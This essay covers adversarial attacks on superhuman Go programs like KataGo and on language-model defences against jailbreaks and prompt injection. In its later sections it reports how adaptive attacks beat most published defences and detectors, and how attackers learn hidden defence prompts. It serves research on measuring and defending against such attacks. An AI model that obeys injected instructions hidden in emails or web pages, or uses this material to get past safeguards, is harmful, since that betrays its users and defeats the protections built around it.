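KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than people when it searches ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. Each adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights. Each adversary started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

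The first adversary, trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired KataGo with 14% of KataGo's training compute, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits,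 which take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the results form a three-way cycle. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the spinning-top hypothesis that cycles become rare among the best players. The cycle shows that a very strong player can lose almost every game to a much weaker one. It isn't evidence that strong players often counter one another, because the adversaries are poor players by ordinary standards.

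The rule against early passing also created a new weakness. In some positions the only safe move is to pass, and another adversary learned to steer the repaired KataGo into them. The results form a four-cycle in which the passing adversary beats the original KataGo, the original beats the later adversary, the later adversary beats the repaired KataGo, and the repaired KataGo beats the passing adversary. The passing trick works only when KataGo searches very little or not at all, so the cycle may not hold when it searches more.

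### Why the rating gave no warning

An Elo rating summarises results against the opponents a player has met. KataGo learned by playing itself, and its other opponents were mostly similar programs and people playing ordinary Go. It had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. If the second adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo reflected general strength, the adversary would be rated about 620 points above KataGo and would be the best Go player in the world.

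Wang and colleagues say that their estimate of KataGo's strength assumes transitivity at high levels of play, an assumption their attack violates. They linked KataGo to human ratings through a chain of results. Another program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, an early KataGo had slightly outplayed ELF OpenGo, and the newer KataGo could be compared with the early one. The estimate may be accurate for ordinary opponents, but it can't predict results against an adversary outside the chain.

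Including the adversary in the rating pool would have made little difference. If KataGo had played 10 of its 1,000 rated games against the adversary and lost them all, its overall win rate would have fallen by at most one percentage point.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits per move.

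In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair. The first was to continue training KataGo on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of neural network caused the vulnerability. The table shows the results for adversaries trained against each repaired system. The 27% comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the first row comes from Wang and colleagues.

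| Repaired system | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used versions of the ring attack. Another adversary used a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, and its training took 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

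The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the repairs. For example, at 65,536 visits, the May 2024 version lost twice as often as the December 2023 version, but it faced a different adversary.

The nine-round experiment shows no sign of cycling under the previous section's test, which compares saved attackers with saved defenders. Each side could generally beat opponents from earlier rounds, and the final KataGo beat the first eight adversaries. But steady progress against past opponents doesn't guarantee success against a new one. A separately trained adversary, using less than 5% of the final KataGo's training compute, still won 81% of its games against it at 512 visits. The same adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repair made attacks harder.

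Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage in Go, but their results favour defenders if the defender adapts last. At 256 visits, each retrained KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

Later work has not settled whether a Go program can resist new adversaries. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two types of network. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues had recorded, the new design reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. Recorded games can't adapt to a new opponent, so this figure is comparable to the old adversary's failure against the repaired KataGo rather than to the results in the table. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David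 Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still lists rings among the things Go programs struggle with.

### Published defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences for language models. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Once the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them.

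Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that change the model's prompt, let as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeed, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Adapting the attacks also raised their success rate from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions. Of the four detectors tested, which screen text for attacks, three were beaten more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

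These figures don't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one using its original paper's procedure and the attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks also missed weaknesses. They ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

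Studies from 2026 also find that adaptation raises attack success rates, but by varying amounts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against the defences MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and MELON, much less often than in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different attacks and models, so the lower rates aren't evidence that the defences have improved.

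A defence can also resist attacks by making the model less useful. *PISmith* (2026) retested eight defences against prompt injection and found none that both withstood adaptive attacks and kept the model highly useful for ordinary work.

### How defenders can avoid committing first

Defenders can change their defences. Suppose the defender in the example switches between D1 and D2 at regular intervals, and attackers need part of each interval to change attacks. While D2 is in place, attackers win 20% of the time before they change and 60% afterwards. While D1 is in place, they win 30% and then 90%. Overall,

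attackers' win rate = 75% − 50% × share of each interval they need to adapt

Switching defenses is better than always using D2 only if attackers need more than 30% of each interval to adapt. Attackers who keep both attacks ready can adapt almost immediately, and would win 75% of the time.

A new version of a model may also be easier to attack than the old one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the attack success rate fell from 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% against Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% against Fable 5.1. For single persuasive prompts, the rate rose from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Results for a frozen model may therefore not apply to its next release.

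The defender can also randomise, but the equilibrium mixture holds attackers to a 48% win rate only if they can't tell which defence they are facing. If they can find out with a harmless test message, they will use A1 against D1 and A2 against D2. They then win 72% of the time, more than if the defender had always used D2.

Keeping a defence's details secret gives some protection until attackers learn them. MELON relies partly on a hidden prompt that attackers are assumed not to know. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

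Defenders can also limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker was limited to 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had its full budget. A limit is less useful if attackers can practise on their own copy of the system. The second Go adversary played about a million training games against copies of KataGo. A Go expert on the research team then learned the attack from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time.

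### Defences that have held so far

The defences that have done best in 2026 don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that learned from the defender's responses over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked the model's replies, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that the filter works against that attacker, but the task suits a filter because a developer usually knows which secrets to look for. Code that recognises every harmful answer is much harder to write.

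*AutoDojo* found the strongest resistance in CaMeL and ROPE, two systems that restrict where the inputs to a model's actions may come from. For example, a model under such a restriction might be allowed to send a file only to an address that the user typed, whatever a web page told it to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for defences that control a model's actions, and says that nobody yet knows whether these defences would withstand a strong attacker who had optimised against them.

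A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) gives a proof that untrusted text can't authorise an action in its system, and all 12 adaptive attempts to do so failed. Twelve failures alone are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, so the proof is the main evidence that the system resists such attacks. The proof applies only if the real system matches its assumptions, and the paper's separate defence against injected instructions has no such guarantee.

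### What frozen entrants can measure

A tournament between frozen entrants measures how well existing attacks work against existing defences. That is enough to check whether an update has brought back an old weakness, or to estimate losses to attackers who reuse known methods. The tournament can't measure a defence's worst case, because the best attack against that defence may not be in the pool.

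For the same reason, exploitability found by searching for attacks is a lower bound:

win rate of the best attack found ≤ win rate of the best attack that exists

In Go, this bound rose with the attacker's training compute. Against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, Wang and colleagues' second adversary won 65% of its games after training with 4.7% of KataGo's training compute, 94% with 7.6%, and 95.7% with 14%. KataGo was the same throughout, so a team with a third of the compute would have reported a much less serious weakness.

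Subtracting the value of the game from an attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. In Go, that value is 50% if players take each colour equally often, because two perfect players would each win half their games. A 97.3% win rate therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. The 47% win rate against the May 2023 version doesn't show that its exploitability was above zero, because even a perfect player can lose half its games to an equal. It still suggests a weakness, since the ring attack is such a poor strategy against people.

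Failing to find a successful attack is weak evidence that a system is safe. Three of the adversaries in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, which made those versions look robust. The final adversary beat all three versions, so the researchers think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

Luck can also push a measured win rate above the true one, particularly if a researcher tries many attacks and reports the best. Running the chosen attack again in new contests corrects this. To compare two defences, the researcher also needs to search for attacks on each with the same number of queries, computing power and knowledge of the design. Otherwise, one defence may have a lower attack success rate only because the search against it was weaker.

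A frozen attacker's win rate against the hardest defender in the pool is an upper bound on its worst-case win rate, because a defender that adapts to it may do better than any in the pool. For example, once KataGo had trained on ring positions, the second adversary lost nearly every game until it was retrained.
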